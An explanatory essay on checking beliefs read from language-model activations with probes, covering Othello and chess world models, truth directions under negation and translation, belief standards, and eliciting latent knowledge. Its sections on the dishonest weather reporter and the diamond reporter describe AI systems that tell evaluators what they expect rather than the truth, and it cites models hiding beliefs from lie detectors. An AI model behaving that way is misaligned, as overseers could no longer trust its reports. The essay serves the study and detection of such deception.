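# Checking Beliefs Decoded from AI Models When No Simulator Can Supply the Answer

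## From board games to open-world beliefs

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. As it processes a sentence, each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each word or word fragment. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations, such as where the pieces stand in a game or whether a sentence is true. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, and Azaria and Mitchell applied the technique to the truth of sentences in 2023. A *decoded belief* is a statement about the world that someone reads from a model's activations, with a probe or another method, and ascribes to the model.

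Decoded beliefs are attractive because a model's activations may carry information that its answers leave out. They are hard to check, though, when no program can compute the correct reading, as a short one can for any position in a board game. Whether a new chemical will contaminate a town's water is one such case. Much of researchers' confidence in probes comes from the board games, so it helps to know exactly how the probes were checked there.

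### How a linear probe scores a sentence

The simplest probe is linear: it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Real models have hundreds or thousands of activations per layer, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model reads "The city of Paris is in France", and at the last word its activations, measured from their average over many sentences, are 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5. Suppose the probe's weights are 1.5, −0.5 and 1.0. The score is

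(0.8 × 1.5) + (−1.2 × −0.5) + (0.5 × 1.0) = 2.3.

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this score into a probability of about 0.91 that the sentence is true. If "The city of Paris is in Italy" gives activations of −0.6, 0.4 and −0.2, the score is −1.3 and the probability is about 0.21.

Researchers train the weights by feeding the model many sentences whose truth they know, recording the activations, and adjusting the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses this method, with 70% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. The weights also define a *truth direction*, a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Bürger and colleagues (2024), who added some processing steps and classified unambiguous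 statements with 94% accuracy using activations from a middle layer of the small model Llama-3-8B.

In *steering*, researchers add some multiple of such a direction to the activations while the model runs and observe how the output changes. If they subtract the three weights from the Paris activations, they get −0.7, −0.7 and −0.5, and the probe's probability drops from 0.91 to 0.23. That drop follows arithmetically from the subtraction, so it isn't evidence about the model. To learn about the model, researchers have to check whether the rest of the network, working from the altered activations, treats Paris as a city outside France.

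Two scores recur in this field. The *AUROC* of a reader is the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics* that it needs no cut-off between "true" and "false". The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. AUROC depends only on ranking, so a reader that ranked every true statement above every false one but never gave a probability above 0.1 would have a perfect AUROC and a bad Brier score.

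### Othello and chess

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may flip several times in a game, so working out who owns a square from a list of moves requires tracking the flips.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million random legal games of Othello. It received only lists of moves, with no board and no rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorisation could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers retrained the network without any games that began with one of the opening moves, a quarter of all possible games,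 and tested it on the full range of games.

They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. A simple program can compute the true board after any sequence of moves, so labels could be generated automatically. Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty had error rates of at least 20%. A probe with one extra, nonlinear layer reduced the error rate to 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong on about a quarter of squares. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises the obvious worry that a nonlinear probe can do some computation itself, so the probe, rather than the model, may have worked out the board.

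The editing experiment addressed that worry. Li and colleagues picked a square, altered the activations until the probe decoded a different disc there, and let the model finish its computation. The rules of the game determined which moves were legal on the altered board. The researchers compared these N legal moves with the model's top N predictions and counted both wrong inclusions and omissions. The edited model averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 for the unedited model's predictions scored against the same altered boards. On a second set of boards, which no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The second set is the stronger test because those boards cannot have appeared in the model's training data.

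A year later Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network as Li and colleagues but labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, instead of black, white and empty. The accuracy of a linear probe rose from 75% to 99.6%. The new labels also made editing simple. Adding a multiple of the probe's direction at each layer flipped a disc with 0.10 errors per case, against 2.72 without the edit, and erased one with 0.02 against 2.73. The researchers could tell that the new labels were better because they had the true board to compare with.

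*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) moved to chess, using 16 million games played by people. Each square now had 13 possible states. Linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% on an untrained network. To edit the model's board state, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move, subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, and sampled new moves. In the larger of two models, 92% of these moves were legal on the board without the piece. Without the edit, 40.5% were legal, mostly because the model kept moving the removed piece.

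Later work has strengthened parts of this picture and weakened others. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that a reader can get 80% of Othello squares right without computing any flips, using only who last placed a disc where. The old black-and-white linear probe scores lower than this, at about 74% in Garg's replication, so its score was not evidence of an internal board. The mine-and-yours probe reaches 99% and closes 92% of the gap between that 80% baseline and a perfect score.

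The evidence is mixed on whether models use the boards that probes can read. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found a readable board in single-layer Othello networks, but changing it did not change the moves as expected. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, kept the network fixed and simplified the rules of Othello. The board stayed easy to decode under every set of rules, but each simplification made edits to it less effective, even in a variant where the next move still depends on the whole board. They connect this with the idea that a network need only keep whatever summary of the past helps it predict, which may not match the board a human would draw.

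Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models for *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* and concluded that in most of them the decoded board plays no causal part in choosing the next move. This seems to conflict with Karvonen's 92%, perhaps partly because the two studies read the board from different layers. Balogh and Jelasity used the last layer, while Karvonen's probes were most accurate well before it, and Hazineh and colleagues had already found that edits in late layers of Othello models can fail where decoding succeeds. Balogh and Jelasity also built an opponent that plays only legal moves but picks those most likely to provoke an illegal reply. It succeeded in nearly every game against most of the models. In ordinary tests, the best of them made legal moves 99.98% of the time, so such tests can miss failures that a targeted search finds.

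Even so, researchers have checked the Othello board at least as thoroughly as anything else decoded from a language model. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of Othello variants in which the same moves lead to different boards. They found that probes from one variant could edit a network's representation of another variant's board almost as well as that variant's own probes. They recommend validating tools on such games, where the answer is known, before using them where it is hidden.

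### What a town's water supply lacks

Suppose a town is considering changing the chemical it uses to treat its drinking water and asks a language model for advice. The model recommends the change, but a reader trained on the model's activations decodes "this change will raise lead levels within a year". This statement is typical of what people would want from such a reader. It is specific and important, and no one can look up whether it is true.

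The rules engine, the program that applies the game's rules, could supply unlimited labels. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games to train their probes on, with the correct state of every square after every move. The town's case offers at most one label, which arrives after a year. If the probe's reading leads the council to drop the plan, nobody will learn what the lead would have done. Other towns have made similar changes, but there are far fewer of them than there are games, and their pipes differ. Researchers do have many labels for easy sentences, like the one about Paris. They can train a probe on those, but the easy labels cannot confirm that the direction it finds also applies to forecasts about lead. Easy labels can also mislead. Garg found that in two widely used sets of sentences comparing numbers, the wording alone predicts the right label 97% to 99% of the time, so a probe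 could score very well on them without detecting anything like truth.

The engine also gave the exact consequences of an edit: when one disc is flipped, it lists every move that should become legal and every move that should stop being legal. Researchers who steer a model towards "lead will rise" can form sensible expectations about the effect, but they have no such list to count errors against. The model might warn the council or propose testing the taps first. It might also reasonably still recommend the change, because it rates some other danger in the water as worse. Even if warnings appear, the direction may only have made the model more likely to warn about everything.

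Finally, the engine came with a complete list of variables. In Othello, the contents of the sixty-four squares and the player to move determine which moves are legal. Because the list was complete, Garg could work out how far a reader would get without the flips, and Karvonen could see that deleting one pawn had blurred the others. Nobody can write a complete list for the town. It would include the age of the pipes and the acidity of the water, but also things unrelated to water that could still produce the reading, such as how the council phrased its question or what a cautious engineer would be expected to write. Each of these is a *rival explanation*, something other than the model's belief that would produce the same reading. Researchers could name and measure the main rivals in Othello, but for the town they first have to think of what the rivals might be.

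Researchers can still check some beliefs without a game engine, because some facts are settled, some statements logically exclude others, and programs can partly simulate some domains. But each of these provides only part of what the engine did, and they have to argue case by case how much each one helps.

### Whose belief, and is it true?

Two different doubts can attach to the reading about lead. The *attribution question* is whether the model holds the decoded belief. The *accuracy question* is whether the decoded belief is true of the world. (What it takes for a representation to count as a belief is a problem of its own; for now, it is enough that the model in some sense expects the lead to rise and works from that expectation.)

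In Othello, the model plays nearly without error, so a correct description of its internal board is much the same as a correct description of the real one. The game engine helped check both accuracy, through comparison with the true board, and attribution, through edits to the internal board. But the nonlinear probe still got 1.7% of squares wrong, and the error rate alone could not show whether the model had lost track of a disc or the probe had misread it.

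In the water supply example, the outcome doesn't establish whether the model held the decoded belief. Suppose a decoder reports that the model expects lead levels to rise after a change to a town's water supply. If the levels do rise, the decoded belief was true, but the decoder may only have been reacting to words like "pipes" and "chemical", while the model had no expectation either way. If the levels stay flat, the model may well have held the belief and been wrong, as people often are, or it may have thought a rise merely likely.

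*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction for what models say. It defines honesty as agreement between a model's statements under pressure and its beliefs, and accuracy as agreement between its beliefs and the facts. Among the models compared, those with more training compute were clearly more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). To find out what a model believed, the researchers asked it several times without pressure and looked for consistent answers. Decoding a belief is supposed to make these questions unnecessary, but it is useful only if the model actually holds the decoded belief.

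Some evidence suggests that probes track a model's own beliefs more closely than the facts. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applies probes trained on true and false sentences to answers that models had generated. The readings could differ from what was correct, but they helped predict when a model would retract an answer, which fits belief better than truth. Other explanations remain possible. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports truth probes with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.99 on two models but warns that they may track how coherent or likely a sentence is.

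The two questions also matter to different people. The town's water engineer wants to know about the lead and would take a true warning from any source, even a reader that misinterpreted the model. An auditor who suspects that the model withheld a warning needs to answer the attribution question, for which a mistaken belief about lead matters as much as a correct one.

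## What theory says an unlabelled check can establish

To check whether a model holds a decoded belief, an auditor needs some idea of what holding a belief involves. In Othello, it was enough that the decoded board was correct and that editing it changed the moves, but beliefs about the wider world require more. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a representation meets all four, the more sense it makes to call it a belief.

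### Four standards for a belief

*Accuracy* means that the readings are mostly right on questions where researchers have good reason to think the model knows the answer. People attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs so well, and beliefs that were mostly false would not explain that. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training text. But judging what a model should conclude from most of the internet is much harder than judging whether a sentence is true.

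Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. A probe that had learned one of those properties would score just as well. Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were trained on sentences without negations, had a similar problem. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that these probes did not generalise to simple negations. Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". Training the probes on other negated sentences did not fix this.

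*Coherence* means that the readings fit together. If a reader gives "Paris is in France" a high probability, it should give the negation a low one, and rewording the sentence should make no difference. The reader should also work on compound sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Coherence can be checked without labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. But coherence alone is too weak a test, since what most Westerners believe is also roughly coherent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of a set of questions can perfectly satisfy the consistency condition of one leading method.

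*Uniformity* means that the model represents truth in the same way across subjects, so that one probe works for all of them. This standard is partly for the researchers' convenience. A model might track truth in one way for numbers and in another for places. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but nobody would know where to look for its belief about a new subject. They cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that the truth direction seemed to differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. Uniformity isn't enough to identify beliefs on its own either, since a probe could presumably read the tense of a verb in the same way in every subject.

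*Use* means that the model relies on the representation when it produces its output, as people rely on their beliefs. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model switches from recommending the umbrella to recommending the newspaper, that would be evidence of use. Testing for use is difficult because what a model does with a belief also depends on what else is going on inside it. A model that aims to inform and a model that aims to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but they would say very different things. Use alone does not show that a representation is the model's own belief, because a model that tailors its advice to the user's opinions must also represent those opinions, and editing that representation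 would change the advice too.

On the town's question about lead, researchers can test coherence immediately and can try to test use. They can't test accuracy until the outcome is known, and the open question is whether uniformity holds between easy sentences and forecasts.

### Is there a stable belief to decode?

Some sceptics argue that a language model can't know or believe anything, because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching that goal. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth, at least in some domains, as a by-product. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. This reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that perhaps no representation in a model meets their standards for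 belief.

An empirical version of the objection is harder to answer. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five basic commitments: that the Earth is round, evolution is true, the Moon landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. They offered no evidence against any of these, but appealed to friendship and trust or argued that a model's convictions are only statistics from its training data. All eight models available in October 2025 gave way on at least one commitment, as did their eight successors in February 2026, although some of the newer models held out longer and resisted the appeals to friendship.

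A model that gives up the claim that the Earth is round may still have a view about lead worth decoding. The experiment counted a model as giving way even if it only suspended judgement, and did so in only one run out of five. The models may also have been playing along. Sokol and colleagues say that their results do not settle what the models represent internally, and they suggest probing the activations at the moment when a model gives way. A good reader would be most valuable here, because it could show whether a model that writes "The Earth is flat" still represents the Earth as round.

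The best evidence on the other side comes from Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and how a social science experiment turned out. They asked 16 questions about each case, including requests for a probability, plain decisions and offers of bets. They then fitted a statistical model in which all 16 answers depend on a single number between 0 and 1, interpreted as a degree of belief. They inferred this number from some answers and used it to predict the others.

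For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and allowing a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less predictable. So capable models behave, at least in these areas, as if they had fairly stable degrees of belief. This doesn't show where in the activations the belief is, or even that it is the model's own. A model that always answered as a careful doctor would could be just as predictable.

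Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs can change as it reasons. They had two models think through the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each line of thought. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of thought. A decoded belief therefore belongs to one run at one point in the reasoning. If researchers decode "lead will rise" in one run and test it in another, the test may fail even though the reading was right.

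### The dishonest weather reporter

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on a model's behaviour cannot guarantee that the model will learn to report any beliefs it has, even if all the feedback is correct. Training that did guarantee this would make decoding unnecessary. Their reasoning also applies to many checks on probes.

Their running example is an AI weather reporter that receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Some questions are about sunshine, which the station does not measure, but the AI can make a good guess because sunshine affects the other measurements. The developers see the same reports and also have to guess, so their feedback can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining. The AI is *truthful* if its answer is correct, and *honest* if it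 gives the answer it considers most probable.

The developers reward the AI when its answer matches their own best guess. Suppose they train it only on days when the reports leave no doubt about the sun, so that their guess is always right. An honest AI, which works out whether the sun was shining and says so, will be rewarded every time. An *evaluation simulator*, which works out what the developers will conclude from the report and says that, will be too. The two give the same answer on every training day, so the feedback can't favour either.

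After training, the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". Suppose that the AI learns about this but the developers don't, and that they take still air as a sign of clear skies. The honest AI disregards the gauge and answers "cloudy". The evaluation simulator knows about the gauge too, but it predicts that the developers will conclude "sunny", so it answers "sunny". (Friedl and colleagues use the jammed gauge to show how a capable AI adapts to change, and illustrate this last step with an AI that judges computer code, but the logic is the same.)

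The proof compares two ways of scoring answers. U gives a point for the answer that is most probably true, and V gives a point for matching the evaluator. If the evaluator never errs in the training situations, the same behaviour maximises both scores there. An AI that maximises V in every situation therefore also maximises U in training, so a method that could produce any AI with the best possible training score could produce this one. If the evaluator would err in even one situation outside training, this AI will answer dishonestly there.

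The theorem assumes that the training method is *indifferent*, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce either an honest AI or a dishonest one. It shows that the AI may be dishonest, but not how probable that is. Real training methods have biases, and some bias might favour honesty, perhaps because simulating an evaluator takes extra computation. But the developers would need an argument for this that is independent of the feedback.

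A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator's feedback contains mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the best possible score is an evaluation simulator. For example, if the developers always mistake bright, overcast days for sunny ones, the AI scores best by calling those days sunny too.

Both results are about training strategies (choices of reward, data and learning algorithm) where the reward depends only on what the developers can observe. Neither covers methods that read a model's activations, and Friedl and colleagues leave the use of such methods for feedback to future work. So the theorem does not rule out a probe that finds what a model believes. In practice, though, finding beliefs this way has been hard. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that lie detectors that read activations got much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

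### Checks on questions with known answers

An older argument suggests that reading activations does not avoid the problem by itself. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. People train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter has access to the AI's internal computation, but people can train it only on cases they understand. It might become a *direct translator*, which puts what the AI has worked out into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. The two give identical answers on the training cases, even if the people never make a mistake. Their answers differ when a thief tampers with the camera too cleverly for anyone to notice.

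A probe trained on easy sentences is a very small reporter of this kind. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person, so it could report what a person would say, rather than what the model believes, only if the model already represented the person's answer. That seems quite likely for a model trained on human writing and ratings.

Suppose a probe gets 10,000 easy sentences right. This rules out luck and many other explanations. But if "the model believes it" and "a person would say it" predict the same reading for every sentence, the result does not favor either explanation, and another 10,000 sentences of the same sort would not help. Researchers need questions to which they know the answer but for which the two explanations predict different readings. For the town's water, they might use past cases where most engineers expected no problem and the lead rose anyway, provided that the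 model had some way to predict the rise.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods for extracting a model's judgement, including probes trained without labels and a probe trained only on easy comparisons of numbers. They used statements from a fact-checking website, each labelled for factual correctness and, separately, for political leaning. Although the prompt asked about factual correctness, all but one family of methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth. The researchers could detect this because they had both sets of labels. They warn that on a subject without labels, the same failure could go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

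### Three rival explanations

Any check on a decoded belief should say which rival explanation it is meant to exclude. Three rivals come up again and again.

One is *surface wording*, where the reader responds to particular words or to the sentence's grammar. The probes that failed on negated sentences may have done this.

Another is *a human judge's verdict*, what a competent person would conclude from the same material. This is the explanation behind the human simulator and the evaluation simulator. It is hard to exclude because competent people are usually right about the questions researchers can check. If the council's documents make the new chemical look dangerous, a reader that tracks the judge's verdict will report that lead will rise, even if the model has detected a detail that makes the danger unlikely.

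The remaining rival is *the opinion of a user or character in the prompt*. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated it with film reviews. They told a model that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied, and after each review they said she thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. Probes trained without labels, which had previously done well at telling positive reviews from negative ones, now predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. In a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. Canavan and colleagues found a milder effect with maths problems. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. A worried councillor who writes "I'm sure this will put lead in our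 water" could have the same effect as Alice.

### What a passed check is worth

A simple rule from probability theory puts all such checks on a common scale:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the probability that the reading is right divided by the probability that a named rival is right, before the check. The posterior odds are the same ratio after the check. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of passing the check if the reading is right, divided by the probability of passing if the rival is right.

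Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that the model expects lead to rise and that the probe is only tracking a human judge's verdict. A correct reading would pass a certain check with probability 0.9, and a reading that only tracks the judge would pass it with probability 0.6. A pass therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability that the reading is correct from 50% to 60%. Passing three independent checks like this one multiplies the odds by 1.5³ = 3.375 and raises the probability from 50% to 77%.

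Checks are independent if, whichever explanation is true, passing one doesn't make passing the next more likely. Three versions of the same test are not independent. If anything that passes one is certain to pass the others, the second and third passes have a ratio of 1, and the auditor's confidence stays at 60%. Two decoding methods trained on the same labels raise a similar problem.

A failed check is also evidence. With these numbers, a right reading fails a check with probability 0.1 and the rival fails with probability 0.4, so one failure lowers the probability that the reading is right from 50% to 20%. Eight independent passes would be needed to raise it from 50% to above 95%. If a right reading passed a check 95% of the time and the rival only 5% of the time, a single pass would raise it from 50% to 95%, so one well-chosen check can provide more evidence than a long series of weak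 ones.

The ratio also depends on the rival. Suppose the auditor gives the reading and each of the three rivals a probability of 25%, and the probe then passes a rewording test that is good at catching probes that follow surface wording:

| Explanation | Before | Chance of passing | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model holds the belief | 25% | 0.9 | 30% |
| Surface wording | 25% | 0.3 | 10% |
| A human judge's verdict | 25% | 0.9 | 30% |
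| The opinion of a user or character | 25% | 0.9 | 30% |

The test has a ratio of 3 against surface wording, but it raises the probability of the reading by only five percentage points, because it raises the probability of each of the other two rivals just as much.

All these figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Researchers can sometimes measure how often a rival passes by deliberately building a reader that follows it, for example by training a probe on Alice's opinions and running the same check on it. To measure how often a correct reading passes, they need cases where they already know what the model believes. The calculation omits any rival nobody has thought of, so the 77% compares only the two explanations the auditor considered.

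### Beliefs that are held and false

A model may really hold the decoded belief and be wrong. The reading then describes the model correctly, so this is not a rival explanation. The reading should pass every check on attribution, even though the town would have been misinformed.

Friedl and colleagues describe two football referees who make honest mistakes. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and passes on one of their rare errors. Nobody in that position could have done better. The other has all the necessary information but wrongly suspects the linesmen of taking bribes, so ignores their correct report and disallows a good goal. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent's best guesses are always correct, but only if its observations settle the answer. Greater capability would therefore prevent the second referee's kind of mistake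 but not the first's. If the lead level depends on the age of pipes that no document mentions, even an excellent model may have to guess.

The town's water engineer therefore needs a second calculation, to find the probability that lead will rise. Suppose the auditor is 77% sure that the model expects a rise. Suppose also that such expectations come true 70% of the time when a model really has them, and that lead rises in 30% of cases where the reading was spurious. The probability of a rise is then (0.77 × 0.7) + (0.23 × 0.3), or about 61%. Even if further checks made the auditor certain that the model expects a rise, that probability would be only 70%.

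## Whether readings survive rewording, negation, translation and a change of topic

We can check the reading about lead by writing the decoded belief in several ways and reading the activations each time. "This change will raise lead levels within a year" should score about the same as "A year from now, the tap water will contain more lead because of this change", and so should a French translation. "This change will not raise lead levels within a year" should score low if the original scored high. If rewording or translating the sentence changes its score, the probe is probably responding to the wording rather than the meaning.

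Researchers also run a version of this test on the probe itself, training it on one kind of sentence and checking whether it works on another. This requires labels for both kinds, so they can't run it on forecasts about a particular town, but it indicates how far a truth direction found on easy sentences generalizes.

### Negation

In the early tests by Levinstein and Herrmann, probes trained only on affirmative sentences classified 37% to 41% of negated science facts correctly, which is worse than guessing. This suggests the probes had learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but partly reverses in negated ones.

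In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that true and false statements separate along two directions in the activations. One is a general truth direction that works for both affirmative and negated sentences. The other depends on the sentence's polarity, pointing towards "true" for affirmative sentences and towards "false" for negated ones.

Simple arithmetic shows why this would mislead a probe. Let *g* be the strength of the general part and *p* the strength of the polarity-dependent part. A true affirmative sentence is at (*g*, *p*) and a false one is at (−*g*, −*p*), so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns weights proportional to (*g*, *p*). A true negated sentence is at (*g*, −*p*), so the probe gives it a score of *g*² − *p*².

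| Strengths (*g*, *p*) | "Paris is in France" | "Paris is not in Italy" | Result on negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5 | −3 | reversed |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | no better than guessing |
| 2, 1 | 5 | 3 | correct |

A probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences can learn to ignore the part of the truth signal that reverses under negation. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this idea. It detected a model's lies in realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

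The row of the table that applies seems to depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained a separate probe at every layer of four models, and reports mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false almost perfectly on other sentences of that form. On sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

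The researchers also measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 of it and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and in later layers the general direction explained the larger share. The rows of the table follow the same order. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so their two directions may describe a stage in the model's processing more than the way it finally represents truth.

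Whether a probe survives negation also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Success meant only an AUROC above 0.5, a low bar because 0.5 is chance level. Bao and colleagues conclude that probes failed in earlier work because weaker models do not represent truth consistently, and that simple probes are good enough when the model does.

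Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained new probes on the negated sentences and found that these worked about as well as probes for the originals, so they attributed the failure to the old probes rather than the model. The two findings are compatible because a model can separate true negated sentences from false ones along a different direction from the one it uses for affirmative sentences. A new probe will then succeed where the old one fails. Bao and colleagues also read Llama-3.1-8B at about layer 12, where the two directions are equally strong, which may help explain the model's mixed result.

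An auditor reading the middle or late layers of a capable model should therefore expect a good truth probe to pass the negation test, and should worry if it doesn't.

### Extra steps, instructions and typing errors

Forecasting lead in water differs from judging a simple statement about Paris, or its negation, because the model has to combine several pieces of information, such as the age of the pipes and the acidity of the water. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* varied the need to combine information separately from the difficulty of the facts, using statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." To judge this statement, a model has to count the German cities as well as recall where each city is.

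Probes trained on single facts about cities transferred well in a later layer to negated sentences and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but poorly to counting. Training on lists of two cities, a slightly harder task, did not help much. That probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five had 0.82, so the activations contained a usable signal that the first probe's direction mostly missed.

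Results were similar for arithmetic. Probes trained on equations with two operations had AUROCs below 0.65 on equations with three, but a probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on simple statements about cities. The number of steps seems to have mattered more than the subject, though sentences with more steps are also longer, so length may be part of the cause.

This is a problem for the town, because most of the training labels come from easy sentences and a forecast probably takes several steps. The problem may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because these probes read a model's activations at the end of a bare statement, before the model can work through the question in writing. A model that has already reasoned to a conclusion about the pipes might represent that conclusion more simply. All four models were also small, with between two and nine billion parameters.

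Other kinds of transfer have gone better. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements, then tested them on logical combinations of statements and on a model's answers to trivia questions. On several topics, the probes handled "and" better than "or". About 55% of the trivia answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those it accepted were correct. So the probe transferred to a different format, but it let many errors through.

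Even a request placed before a statement can change the truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that when "Is the following correct?" came before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts were, in many layers, almost at right angles to those found without it. Different wordings of the request gave similar directions, so it seems to matter whether the model has been asked to judge the statement, but not much how it was asked. A model advising a council hasn't been asked to judge a statement about lead, so a probe trained on such judgements might not fit the model's activations while it writes its advice.

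Haller and colleagues made cruder changes, adding typing errors and stray punctuation and rearranging sentences into the word order of the film character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They retrained their probes on the altered sentences, so a drop in performance could not come merely from using an old probe on new text. Across ten models, true and false statements generally became harder to separate as the text became more unusual, as measured by how poorly the model could predict it. On one set of simple statements, all three of their methods started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and then declined. On exam questions, the decline was about as steep for those the model had answered correctly as for the full set, so it wasn't confined to facts the model didn't know.

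Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is shallow and depends on resemblance to the training text. That may be too strong, because a person might also be less sure whether a badly garbled sentence is true if it is hard to tell what it means. They acknowledge that their changes are artificial and that natural paraphrases would be a better test but are difficult to generate automatically. An auditor would mostly use natural paraphrases, so the results are a stronger reason to check a reading on several ordinary wordings than to reject it for failing on a garbled one.

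### Translation

*Truth is Universal* was summarised online by one of its authors, and a reader asked whether the general truth direction might combine several features that would no longer occur together in, say, French. The author replied that this was possible. The direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and different final punctuation, but nobody could test every change.

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, gave eight models the same 1,500 claims in eight languages and asked for a verdict on each. They also trained a separate probe for each language. The probes were nearly as good outside English (average AUROC 0.910) as in English (0.935), sometimes even when the model's own verdicts were barely better than guessing. In Arabic, the smallest model's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.523, while a probe on the same model's activations reached 0.871.

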